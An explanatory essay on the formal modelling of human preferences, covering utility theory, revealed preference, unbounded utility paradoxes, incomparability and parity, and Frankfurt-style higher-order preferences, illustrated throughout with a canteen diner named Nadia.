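# Can human preferences be modelled and predicted, and what are the limits?

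## What it means to model a preference

To prefer one thing to another is to rate it higher when comparing the two. A model of a person's preferences is a formal description of those comparisons, exact enough for someone else to work out from it what the person would choose. Economists build such models to forecast demand, psychologists to explain decisions, and engineers of recommendation systems to predict what a viewer will watch next. Philosophers are also interested in preferences because some theories of well-being hold that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences.

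People disagree about whether such a model could cover all of a person's preferences or only narrow ones, such as what they buy. The disagreement is often smaller than it seems, because the two sides mean different things by "model".

### Ranking meals

Suppose Nadia eats at a canteen that serves ten dishes. For any two dishes, say curry and pizza, she may find the first at least as good as the second. Theorists write this as curry ≽ pizza, and they call all such facts together her preference relation. If curry ≽ pizza and not the reverse, she strictly prefers curry. If both hold, she is indifferent between them. A preference in this sense always belongs to someone and is always comparative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, so liking curry is not by itself a preference.

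Most of the theory assumes that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for every pair of dishes, she ranks one above the other or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she likes curry at least as much as pizza, and pizza at least as much as soup, she also likes curry at least as much as soup.

Modellers assume completeness mostly for convenience. If Nadia knows that she wants the curry, she doesn't need to rank the other nine dishes, and people cannot rank some pairs of options even when they try.

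Transitivity has a better argument behind it, the "money pump", which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose Nadia prefers curry to pizza, pizza to soup, and soup to curry, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Holding the curry, she pays to get the soup, pays again for the pizza, and pays a third time to get the curry back. She now has the same curry and thirty cents less, and her preferences would lead her to make the same swaps again. The argument isn't conclusive, because it assumes she will keep paying however much she has already lost, and a real person would probably notice the problem by the second round.

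Transitivity can also fail simply because people cannot detect small differences. Suppose Nadia has a thousand cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. Transitivity would then make her indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, but she is not. Theorists can easily fix this by counting a difference as a preference only when it exceeds some threshold.

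A utility function gives each dish a number, higher for dishes she prefers. If her preferences over a finite menu are complete and transitive, such a function always exists, because we can score each dish by counting the dishes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. With ten dishes and no ties, her favourite gets 10 and her least favourite gets 1. Only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave the model unchanged.

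### Reading preferences from choices

Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Under this definition, known as revealed preference, if Nadia takes the curry when she could have taken pizza, then curry is at least as good as pizza for her. Choice data are a list of menus with what she took from each. They accumulate slowly, because one lunch from the full menu of ten dishes compares her pick with the nine others, and ten dishes make 45 pairs.

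The approach is testable because some records of choices fit no stable preference. If Nadia chooses curry when she could have had pizza, she should not choose pizza on another day when she could have had curry, unless she likes the two equally. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Sensible people break this axiom, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her preference between an apple and nothing reverses when the orange is added. An economist can save the axiom by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", which seems right in this case. But redescribing enough options this way would make any record of choices consistent, so the axiom would no longer rule anything out.

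Economists and philosophers still argue about what a preference is. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the behaviourist view that standard economics does not address mental processes and that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Daniel Hausman defends the mentalist view that preferences are states of mind, which combine with beliefs to produce choices. If Nadia is allergic to nuts and wrongly believes that the curry contains some, she may choose the soup even though she would rather eat this curry. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins.

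*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how researchers try to make AI systems act on human values, goes further than Hausman. It argues that preferences are not basic even as mental states, because people construct them from reasons and values, often in response to the context.

For simple forecasting, the behaviourist can ignore most of this. If Nadia has taken soup on forty Mondays, she will probably take it on the next. The mentalist has the advantage when something changes. If a "nut-free" sign appears on the curry, a model that represents her beliefs separately from her preferences can predict that she will switch to it, which a tally of her past lunches cannot do.

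### How much better?

A ranking leaves open whether pizza is nearly as good as curry or barely better than soup. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to answer that by asking about gambles. Call a list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery, and consider Nadia's preferences between lotteries over dishes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
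- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if she ranks curry above pizza and pizza above soup, then some gamble between curry and soup, with a high enough chance of curry, is better than pizza for certain, and some other gamble between the two is worse.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a coin toss between L and some third lottery to a coin toss between M and that same third lottery. The same goes for biased coins, and for indifference.

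If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to dish x and the sums run over all the dishes. In words, she ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. The converse holds too: anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, have put the result into a form that a computer can check, and so have Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*.

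The proof also gives a way to measure utility. Nadia's favourite dish, the curry, gets utility 1, and her least favourite, the soup, gets utility 0. The utility of any dish in between is the chance of curry (with soup otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as having that dish for certain. If that chance is 60 percent for pizza, then pizza has utility 0.6, and she should turn down a fifty-fifty gamble between curry and soup to keep her pizza. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once those two values are set, Nadia's preferences determine the other numbers.

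So eight numbers, one for each dish between the best and the worst, are enough to determine Nadia's preferences over infinitely many lotteries, at least up to rounding. The independence axiom makes most of this simplification possible, but it is also the axiom that people most famously violate, in a pair of gambles known as the Allais paradox. The continuity axiom is also doubtful where values have no upper limit.

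### Choices that vary

Everything so far gives Nadia one fixed answer to each question, but real people's answers vary. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025) notes that when experimenters repeat a question, a substantial share of people's choices flip, whether the repeat comes minutes or days later. A model with one fixed answer has to treat some of those choices as mistakes.

The usual remedy is to predict probabilities. Under the logit rule, the chance that Nadia picks curry from a menu is

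P(curry) = exp(β·u(curry)) / Σ exp(β·u(x)),

where the sum runs over every dish x on the menu and β measures how closely her choices track her utilities. Suppose curry has one unit more utility than pizza and there is nothing else to eat. With β at 0 she picks at random. At 1 she takes the curry 73 percent of the time, at 3 about 95 percent, and as β grows without limit she always does. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula Boltzmann rationality, and they use it to infer what people want from the answers they pick.

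A known oddity of the rule is that the ratio between the chances of choosing any two dishes does not depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose Nadia chooses curry and pizza equally often, and the canteen adds a second curry that she likes equally well and can hardly tell from the first. The formula gives each dish a one-third chance, so her chance of eating curry rises from a half to two thirds, even though she likes curry no more than before. Other models of random choice avoid this by letting her liking for the two curries rise and fall together.

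Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that people often depart from the best option in systematic ways, which random noise around a utility function does not capture. The logit rule always makes the better dish the more likely choice. If Nadia reliably takes whatever dish is at eye level, no positive value of β will fit both her tastes and her choices.

### The size of the model

A model is finite if someone can write it down in finite length, as a table, a formula with a few parameters or a program. Nadia's preferences among ten dishes trivially have a finite model, because someone can write down her ranking. Ten dishes have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 strict rankings, so picking out hers takes about 22 bits, the information in 22 yes-or-no answers.

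Transitivity rules out almost all patterns of answers. Without it, each of the 45 pairs could go either way independently, which allows about 35 trillion patterns, and only around one in ten million of those is a ranking. With it, an interviewer need not ask about all 45 pairs, because the earlier answers imply many of the later ones. *Learning to Acquire Information* (2017) points out that this is a sorting problem, so the number of comparisons needed for n items grows roughly as n log n, more slowly than the number of pairs.

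PrefLib's *Sushi Data* (2014) describes surveys in which Toshihiro Kamishima asked 5,000 people about their taste in sushi. In one survey, respondents saw ten kinds on a screen and ranked them, according to *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (2026). *Uncovering and Displaying the Coherent Groups of Rank Data* (2021) reports that no ranking appeared more than three times. Each respondent's ranking fits in 22 bits, but hardly anyone's full ranking matches another person's. To predict a stranger's ranking, a forecaster has to find partial regularities across people, because looking for an exact match will almost never work.

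A full ranking becomes hard to record when options have many features. If we describe a meal by thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is hot, spicy or contains meat, there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible meals. Nadia's ranking of them is still finite, but writing it down would take about 31 billion bits, nearly four gigabytes. If she made one comparison a second without stopping, she would need almost a thousand years to supply it.

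An additive utility function over the same meals needs thirty numbers, one weight for each feature. The utility of a meal is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If heat is worth 2 to Nadia and spice is worth 3, a hot, spicy meal gets 5 plus the weights of its other features. These thirty weights are enough to rank all of the billion meals.

An additive model assumes that each feature is worth the same whatever it comes with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumptions behind additivity strong, and they can fail. For example, chocolate sauce improves ice cream but ruins fish. With 30 features, a modeller can add a correction for each pair, which takes 435 more numbers, and then one for each triple, which takes another 4,060. Correcting for every combination brings the count back above a billion. So for a finite number of options, the claim that a finite model of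 someone's preferences exists is nearly trivial, and the claim worth debating is that their preferences are regular enough for a small model.

### Four questions, and determinism

"Can preferences be modelled?" can mean at least four things, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

Whether a formal model can represent Nadia's preferences depends on their structure, including any preferences she has about her own preferences, such as wishing she did not want dessert.

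An observer cannot always identify a person's preferences from what she does. She may eat soup every day because she loves it or because it is all she can afford, and the record of her behavior can be the same in either case.

It is possible to predict a person's choices without knowing her preferences. If she eats by a weekly rota, a calendar predicts her lunches perfectly but contains nothing about her tastes. Knowing her tastes also doesn't guarantee a good forecast if her choices vary randomly.

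And if someone does predict her choice, can it still be free?

This last question is often confused with determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that, for humans and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability are "not logically connected at all". Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic picture of determinism, now two centuries old, makes it look like a claim about forecasting because it describes an intelligence that knows every force and position, can analyse them all, and so finds nothing uncertain.

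Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful prediction. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow large, so a finite observer may be unable to forecast very far even if the system follows strict laws. But if Nadia orders coffee on 99 mornings out of 100, the canteen can rely on it whether or not the laws of physics are deterministic.

According to the encyclopedia, determinism alarms people because it suggests that they are marionettes, controlled by causes that go back to long before their birth. Whether such causes exist doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict their effects. A canteen manager's guess about Nadia's lunch, right or wrong, doesn't show whether her choice was determined.

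## Values without a ceiling, and options that cannot be ranked

A common objection to finite models of preference is that human values are unbounded. This can mean that no outcome is best and utility can exceed any number you name, or that there is no end to the distinct things people can value. A miser who only wants more money has values that are unbounded in amount, but cares about just one thing. Someone who takes up a new hobby every year, and would never risk much for any of them, may have endlessly varied values but bounded utility.

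Utility can be bounded even when there is no best outcome. If n years of life have utility 1 − 1/n, every extra year is an improvement, but utility never reaches 1. The problem arises only when utility has no upper bound.

### A gamble with no price

Suppose Nadia's utility has no ceiling, so that some outcome has utility 2, another 4, another 8 and so on. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, she gets the outcome with utility 2ⁿ. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so her expected utility is

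Σ (1/2ⁿ)·2ⁿ = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

This is the St. Petersburg gamble. The eighteenth-century original paid money, and Daniel Bernoulli argued in response that each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. His answer doesn't help here because the payoffs are already in utility.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still holds, since it only covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but the new gamble is hard to value. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine that Lin, who values every dollar equally, wants to bid for a ticket to the money version. If the game stopped after n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars to her, so the full ticket is worth more than any sum of money. But the ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum, so if Lin has something she values above every finite sum, such as true love, she should not swap it for the ticket. Anything she could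 bid is therefore worth either less than the ticket or more. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't help, because each new number would also be too low or too high.

Lin's preference for the ticket also violates the continuity axiom. She values even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it more than any sum of money, so she would never prefer a sure ten dollars to a gamble on the ticket, however poor the odds.

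### Why Savage's axioms imply a ceiling

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences between acts. An act, in his sense, assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and he asked a rational person to rank all conceivable acts, including ones nobody will ever offer her. *On rereading Savage* (2021) goes through his seven axioms. The argument for a ceiling uses these:

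- The sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act is better.
- Small-event continuity: the possible states are so finely divisible that, together with the earlier axioms, there are events of any probability from 0 to 1.
- Strong dominance: if an act as a whole is at least as good as every single outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at least as bad".

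Now suppose that utility has no ceiling. Because there are events of every probability, Nadia has to rank the St. Petersburg gamble, G. Let H be the same gamble except that heads on the first toss pays nothing. By the sure-thing principle, G is better than H. But H is also better than every outcome of G, because its payoffs from the first n tosses alone are worth n − 1, and n can be as large as we like. Strong dominance then makes H at least as good as G, which is a contradiction.

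Savage did not notice that his axioms bound utility when he wrote them. Peter Fishburn later proved that they do, and Savage added the result to his second edition, according to the forum discussion *utility need not be bounded*. Statements of the theorem now include the bound, as in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017).

A theorist can allow unbounded utility by asking Nadia to rank fewer gambles. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms for a set of gambles that all have finite expected utility, and these allow utility to grow without limit. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) similarly extends Savage's theory to cover bell-shaped distributions, which have no largest outcome but do have a finite average. Such theories do not cover the St. Petersburg gamble. One participant in the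 forum discussion objects that this leaves out real preferences, because if a stranger claimed to be God and offered the game for $1,000, some people would give the claim a tiny chance of being true and would still have to decide whether to pay.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

Russell and Isaacs think something is wrong with Lin's preferences, and they describe a case in which she loses money for nothing. She holds one St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town holds another, for a separate series of tosses, and offers to swap it for hers and add $100. The ride costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has just paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home without swapping, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever his ticket had paid, because she values her unplayed ticket above any finite amount.

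Lin has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage's version covers only finitely many answers, but the usual arguments for it also apply to Lin. They are that people who violate the principle can end up with sure losses and will sometimes pay to avoid information. One could reply that each of Lin's decisions was rational when she made it, and that no rule of rationality governs the whole sequence, but this reply would undermine Savage's version just as much.

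With bounded utility, Lin would not have paid the fare, but bounded utility has problems of its own. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹, so the holder will almost certainly die that night.

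Suppose Nadia's utility for x more years is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. She accepts five trades and stops with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years. The sixth trade would lower the chance to 99.4 percent, and she would refuse it even for a billion billion years. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, meaning that no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny loss of probability. If she never refuses such a trade, she is reckless, and will give up any certain prize for a tiny chance of a large enough one. The only other option is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

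Timidity has stranger consequences. If ten billion happy years bring someone close enough to the ceiling, she should reject a change to a coin toss that raises the outcome of heads from 10¹⁰ happy years to 10⁸⁰ but adds one second of misery to tails. And if the ceiling applies to the good in the whole universe, the value of helping the poor today depends on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies.

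Recklessness has its own problems, which do not depend on calculating expected utilities. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas also show that she can construct a gamble like St. Petersburg and must then give up one of two very plausible principles. One is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The other is that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of that other option.

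In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how finely outcomes are divided. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring it, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Ignoring all of them would make the chance of ten happy years worthless.

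Russell and Isaacs aren't comfortable with their own conclusion either, and write of the whole question, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's complaint that bounded utility implies there is some future date for which you should give up a thousand years of bliss, starting then, in exchange for a Snickers bar today.

Both papers are about how a rational person should rank such options. Nobody has ever had to pay out on a St. Petersburg ticket, so the papers are weak evidence about Nadia's actual utility function.

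### Short rules and finite minds

A finite model may be able to describe Nadia's utility even if her utility has no ceiling. For example, the rule u(n) = n, where n is years of happy life, has no ceiling and takes less than a line to write.

A ceiling doesn't guarantee a finite model either. A listener might like or dislike each song in an endless numbered series, in a pattern as irregular as coin tosses. His utilities are all 0 or 1, but there are more such patterns than there are computer programs, so for most of them no program, however long, gives the right answer for every song. Whether a finite model is possible depends on how regular the preferences are, and has little to do with the size of the utilities.

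When outcomes are certain, whether value has a ceiling is partly a matter of notation. We can replace n, the number of years lived, with n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1, and every lifespan keeps its place in the ranking. But the two scales imply different choices when gambles are involved. If u(n) = n, Nadia is indifferent between ten years for certain and a half chance of twenty years, with no years otherwise. On the second scale, she strongly prefers the certain ten years.

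A more promising argument for finite models starts from the limits of the mind. Suppose Nadia can take in only descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, drawn from 100 symbols. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such descriptions, so if we hold her state of mind fixed, a finite model of her possible answers trivially exists, though the full table would not fit in the universe. One of the options would also have the highest utility, but that doesn't show that what she cares about has a ceiling, because the maximum could come from the limit on the length of the descriptions.

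People's limited ability to tell payoffs apart changes how they would treat extreme gambles. If Nadia treats every payoff after the fortieth toss like the fortieth, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth 41 units to her instead of infinitely many. Each of the first 40 tosses contributes one unit, and all the later tosses together contribute one more.

There is some evidence of such lumping. Russell and Isaacs mention a 1992 experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, in which people asked about saving 2,000 birds were willing to pay at least as much as other people asked about 20,000. Perhaps the respondents cared no more about 20,000 birds, or perhaps they never took in the number. A flat curve would be enough to forecast donations in either case, but we would need to know which explanation is right to work out what the respondents wanted. Russell and Isaacs take the result as a reason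 to distrust intuitions about large numbers.

### New things to want

The claim about variety is harder to answer, because people will keep inventing things that aren't on any existing list of preferences. Podcasts didn't exist in 1980, so a complete list of Nadia's mother's preferences that year would have left them out. New concepts can also create new preferences, even without new goods. Once Nadia learns what a carbon footprint is, two stews she used to like equally may differ in a way that matters to her.

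But a model can be a rule instead of a list. The rule u(n) = n ranks numbers that nobody has written down, and a model with weights for thirty features of a meal will rank a dish that the cook invents tomorrow. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people's preferences are about the characteristics of goods. If he was right, many new goods are only new combinations of old characteristics. Choosing the characteristics takes some care, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

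This reply deals with new combinations of existing features, but carbon footprint is a new feature, so the old model has no weight for it. Sometimes a more general rule could supply one. If Nadia has always avoided harming strangers, a forecaster who knows this and some climate science can guess which stew she will choose. In other cases there may be no such rule. Someone who knew all her tastes at age ten might have been unable to tell whether she would come to love opera.

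Even if every list of values will be incomplete, a finite model could still be complete. On any given day Nadia has met finitely many concepts, so some finite model covers her preferences about them. Whether one finite model covers every day depends on whether the later weights follow from facts about her that were there at the start. If new weights kept arriving forever without any pattern, no finite rule would cover them all. But nobody lives forever, so a biographer could write down a finite model of her whole life afterwards. The serious difficulty is writing it in advance. How difficult that is depends on how much a person's values change over the years, which is an empirical question.

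### Rankings without a utility function

Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function even though they are complete, transitive and easy to describe. Suppose Nadia ranks flats by safety and uses comfort only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. Theorists call such a ranking lexicographic. If x is safety and y is comfort, she prefers (x, y) to (x′, y′) exactly when x > x′, or x = x′ and y > y′.

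If x and y can be any real numbers, no real-valued utility function represents this ranking. To see why, suppose there were one, u.

1. For every safety level x, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). There is a gap between these two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction. Pick one and call it q(x).
2. If x′ is safer than x, she prefers even (x′, 0) to (x, 1). So the whole gap for x′ lies above the gap for x, and q(x′) is a different fraction from q(x).
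3. Every real number x would then have a fraction of its own. But the fractions can be numbered first, second, third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers cannot. So u doesn't exist.

The economist Gérard Debreu published the example in 1954, together with conditions under which a utility function does exist. If options are described by finitely many real quantities, one exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuous means that if a series of options, each at least as good as B, approaches an option A, then A is also at least as good as B, and likewise for options at least as bad. Nadia's ranking of flats is not continuous. Flats with comfort 0 and safety 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all better than a flat with safety 0 and comfort 1, but the flat they approach, with 0 for both, is worse.

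Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. The exact requirement is a set of benchmark options that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Whenever she prefers A to B, at least one benchmark must be no better than A and no worse than B. Nadia's ranking would need a separate benchmark for every level of safety, and there are too many levels to number in this way.

The definition of her ranking is itself a finite model, so this shows only that some finite models are not utility functions. The problem disappears if safety and comfort are measured in whole points, or to any fixed number of decimal places. We can then number the flats and give each one the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all the flats n that she likes less. These sums form a utility function that never exceeds 1.

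Lexicographic preferences over gambles cause problems even when there are only three outcomes. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who would rather go to the park than stay at home, but for whom going to the aquarium is an infinitely larger improvement. She always takes the gamble with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only when those chances are equal. Theorists call such preferences non-Archimedean, meaning that one difference in value is infinitely larger than another. No assignment of real numbers to the three outcomes gives her ranking of gambles, but it can be represented by giving each gamble a pair of numbers and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) generalises this to longer sequences of bounded numbers, which are exactly what is needed to represent complete and transitive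 preferences that avoid Lin's problem.

Preferences like Maggie's are hard to detect in practice. If every chance she faces is a multiple of 0.1 percent, we can give home utility 0, the park 1 and the aquarium 1,001, and ordinary expected utility will predict all her choices. Someone who put her child's safety infinitely far above everything else could never accept the risk of driving the child to the cinema. Absolute priority is perhaps more useful as a rule that people impose on purpose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose it for AI systems, so that an instruction to shut down outranks any gain from finishing a task.

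### Neither better, worse nor equal

Nadia sometimes can't rank two options, though this section has so far assumed that she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases by whether she could come to rank them. She may already have a settled ranking and only need to think to find it. She may be able to settle on any of several rankings, with nothing yet to determine which, as may happen with a kind of food she has never tried. Or there may be no way for her to settle on one, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

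The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that someone who finds neither of two options better is not always indifferent between them. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs her argument. Suppose Nadia has tasted the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and finds neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, so if the pie and sorbet had been exactly equal, the pie with cream would now be tastier than the sorbet. But she may still find neither tastier. In that case, the plain pie was not better than the sorbet, worse than it, or equal to it. Chang says that the two are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for things to compare.

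Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the case, since Nadia has tried both desserts and only her own taste matters. The lack of a common unit doesn't seem to explain it either. Most people would have no trouble choosing between the enjoyment of television and that of falling in love, even though there is no unit for comparing them.

Coarse perception, as with the grains of sugar in Nadia's coffee, is a better rival explanation. Suppose she can't notice differences in utility smaller than 1, and that plain pie has utility 0, sorbet 0.6 and pie with cream 1.2. She will then prefer pie with cream to plain pie, but rank neither against the sorbet. A single utility function with a threshold therefore produces Chang's pattern.

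We can tell the two explanations apart by adding a second improvement. If caramel makes the pie with cream noticeably better, then under a fixed threshold Nadia must either prefer the pie with both toppings to the sorbet or prefer the sorbet to the plain pie. This follows from one of the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for the threshold model. If she has neither preference, a fixed threshold cannot be the explanation.

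A modeller could give each dessert a range of utilities instead of a single number, and say that she prefers one dessert to another only when its whole range lies above the other's. If the sorbet's range is wide enough, it overlaps the ranges of all three pies, so the model doesn't rank the sorbet against any of them. But the model fails if each dessert has an improved version and she cannot rank either version of the pie against either version of the sorbet.

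What does fit is a set of utility functions. Nadia prefers A to B when every function in the set rates A higher, and she leaves the pair unranked when the functions disagree. Two functions are enough for the desserts:

| Dessert | If richness matters more | If freshness matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | 10 | 5 |
| Pie with cream | 11 | 6 |
| Sorbet | 5 | 10 |
| Sorbet with mint | 6 | 11 |

Both functions rate each improved dessert above its plain version, but they disagree about every comparison of a pie with a sorbet. For a finite menu, such a set of functions always exists if her strict preferences are transitive and never run in a circle. To build one, we can take every complete ranking that agrees with the preferences she does have, and count A as better than B only when all of those rankings put A higher. Usually far fewer rankings are enough. With ten dishes, a theorem about partial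 orders guarantees that five are always enough, so a model of her incomplete preferences needs at most about 110 bits, compared with 22 for a complete ranking.

Goodman uses Chang's argument to conclude that an objective function, which gives each option a single number, cannot always represent human decisions. That follows if parity is real, but it doesn't rule out other formal models. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley suggests either leaving some pairs unranked or assigning probabilities to different complete rankings, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better and a 30 percent chance that B is. Chang would still object that these approaches treat options that are on a par the same as options that cannot be compared at all.

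Incomplete preferences can also lead Nadia to make trades that leave her worse off. She has pie with cream, and someone offers her sorbet for it. She doesn't think the sorbet is worse, so she may accept. Then someone offers her plain pie for the sorbet, and she may accept again, although she likes plain pie less than the pie with cream she started with. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse, but then her choice between sorbet and plain pie depends on her past trades as well as the options available.

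A model that correctly leaves pie and sorbet unranked for a diner doesn't predict which one she will order. Chang thinks that when the reasons on each side run out, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. If so, a forecaster could not predict the diner's choice from facts about the desserts, but might predict it from her habits. Experimenters often make people choose even when they cannot compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone in this position may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time, and so look irrational to an observer who assumes that her preferences are complete.

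## Preferences about preferences

Suppose Nadia smokes and wishes she didn't want to. She would accept a cigarette if offered one, but she would also accept an offer to remove the craving. A model that ranks smoking above not smoking predicts that she will take the cigarette, but it leaves out her wish not to want it.

Her wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. A complete model of her preferences should presumably include it. But then the model should also include her preferences about that preference, and so on without end. This is a more direct problem for finite models than an unbounded utility scale, because a one-line rule like u(n) = n can describe such a scale.

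### Three addicts

Much of the modern discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt also defines a stronger notion, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take it, and he might even make sure that he couldn't.

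Frankfurt then imagines three addicts who all take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt calls the third a "wanton" because he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to want it.

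Frankfurt uses the three addicts to build a theory of free will. The same record of doses fits all three, but they would behave differently if a pharmacist offered a pill that ends the craving. The unwilling addict would take it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton's choice would depend on ordinary things like the price. A model of first-order preferences can therefore predict every dose correctly and still fail to predict who would take the pill.

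A behaviourist could correctly answer that taking the pill is one more option to be ranked with the rest. But the unwilling addict will probably also join a clinic, avoid certain friends and hand his money to his sister on Fridays. A single second-order preference predicts all of these actions, including those he has never had the chance to take before.

### Ranking the rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1974 paper "Preference among Preferences" brought the idea into decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". "I prefer not smoking to smoking" is also a proposition, so people can rank it too. Nadia can rank "I smoke" above "I don't smoke", and "I prefer not smoking" above "I prefer smoking", without contradicting herself.

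Three years later, the economist Amartya Sen suggested ranking preference rankings themselves. He complained that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her choices and her view of what she ought to do. If she can rank rankings, she can put the most moral one first while acting on a lower one.

Such preferences can seem puzzling. If Nadia prefers smoking, it is unclear why she would want to prefer not smoking, since that would lead her to do what she now regards as worse. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, raises the same puzzle about someone who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If they already like such music, they have no taste to acquire, and if they don't, the concerts they would later choose look like a mistake by their current preferences.

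Hayashi's answer is that a person's present self cares about their later self much as a parent cares about a child. The present self wants the later self to do well by its own standards, but the present self judges which possible later self would be better off. Nadia can therefore think that a version of her without the craving would have a better life, including the evenings without cigarettes. The puzzle arises only if she ranks outcomes without considering the tastes she will have when she gets them.

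A more practical difficulty is size. The ten canteen dishes can be strictly ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Recording Nadia's order of preference over all those rankings would take about 74 million bits, or nine megabytes, and at one comparison a second she would need more than two years to work it out. Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025), in *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, consider it infeasible to ask people for such an ordering, and cite Sen's remark that it is unrealistic to suppose anyone has one fully worked out.

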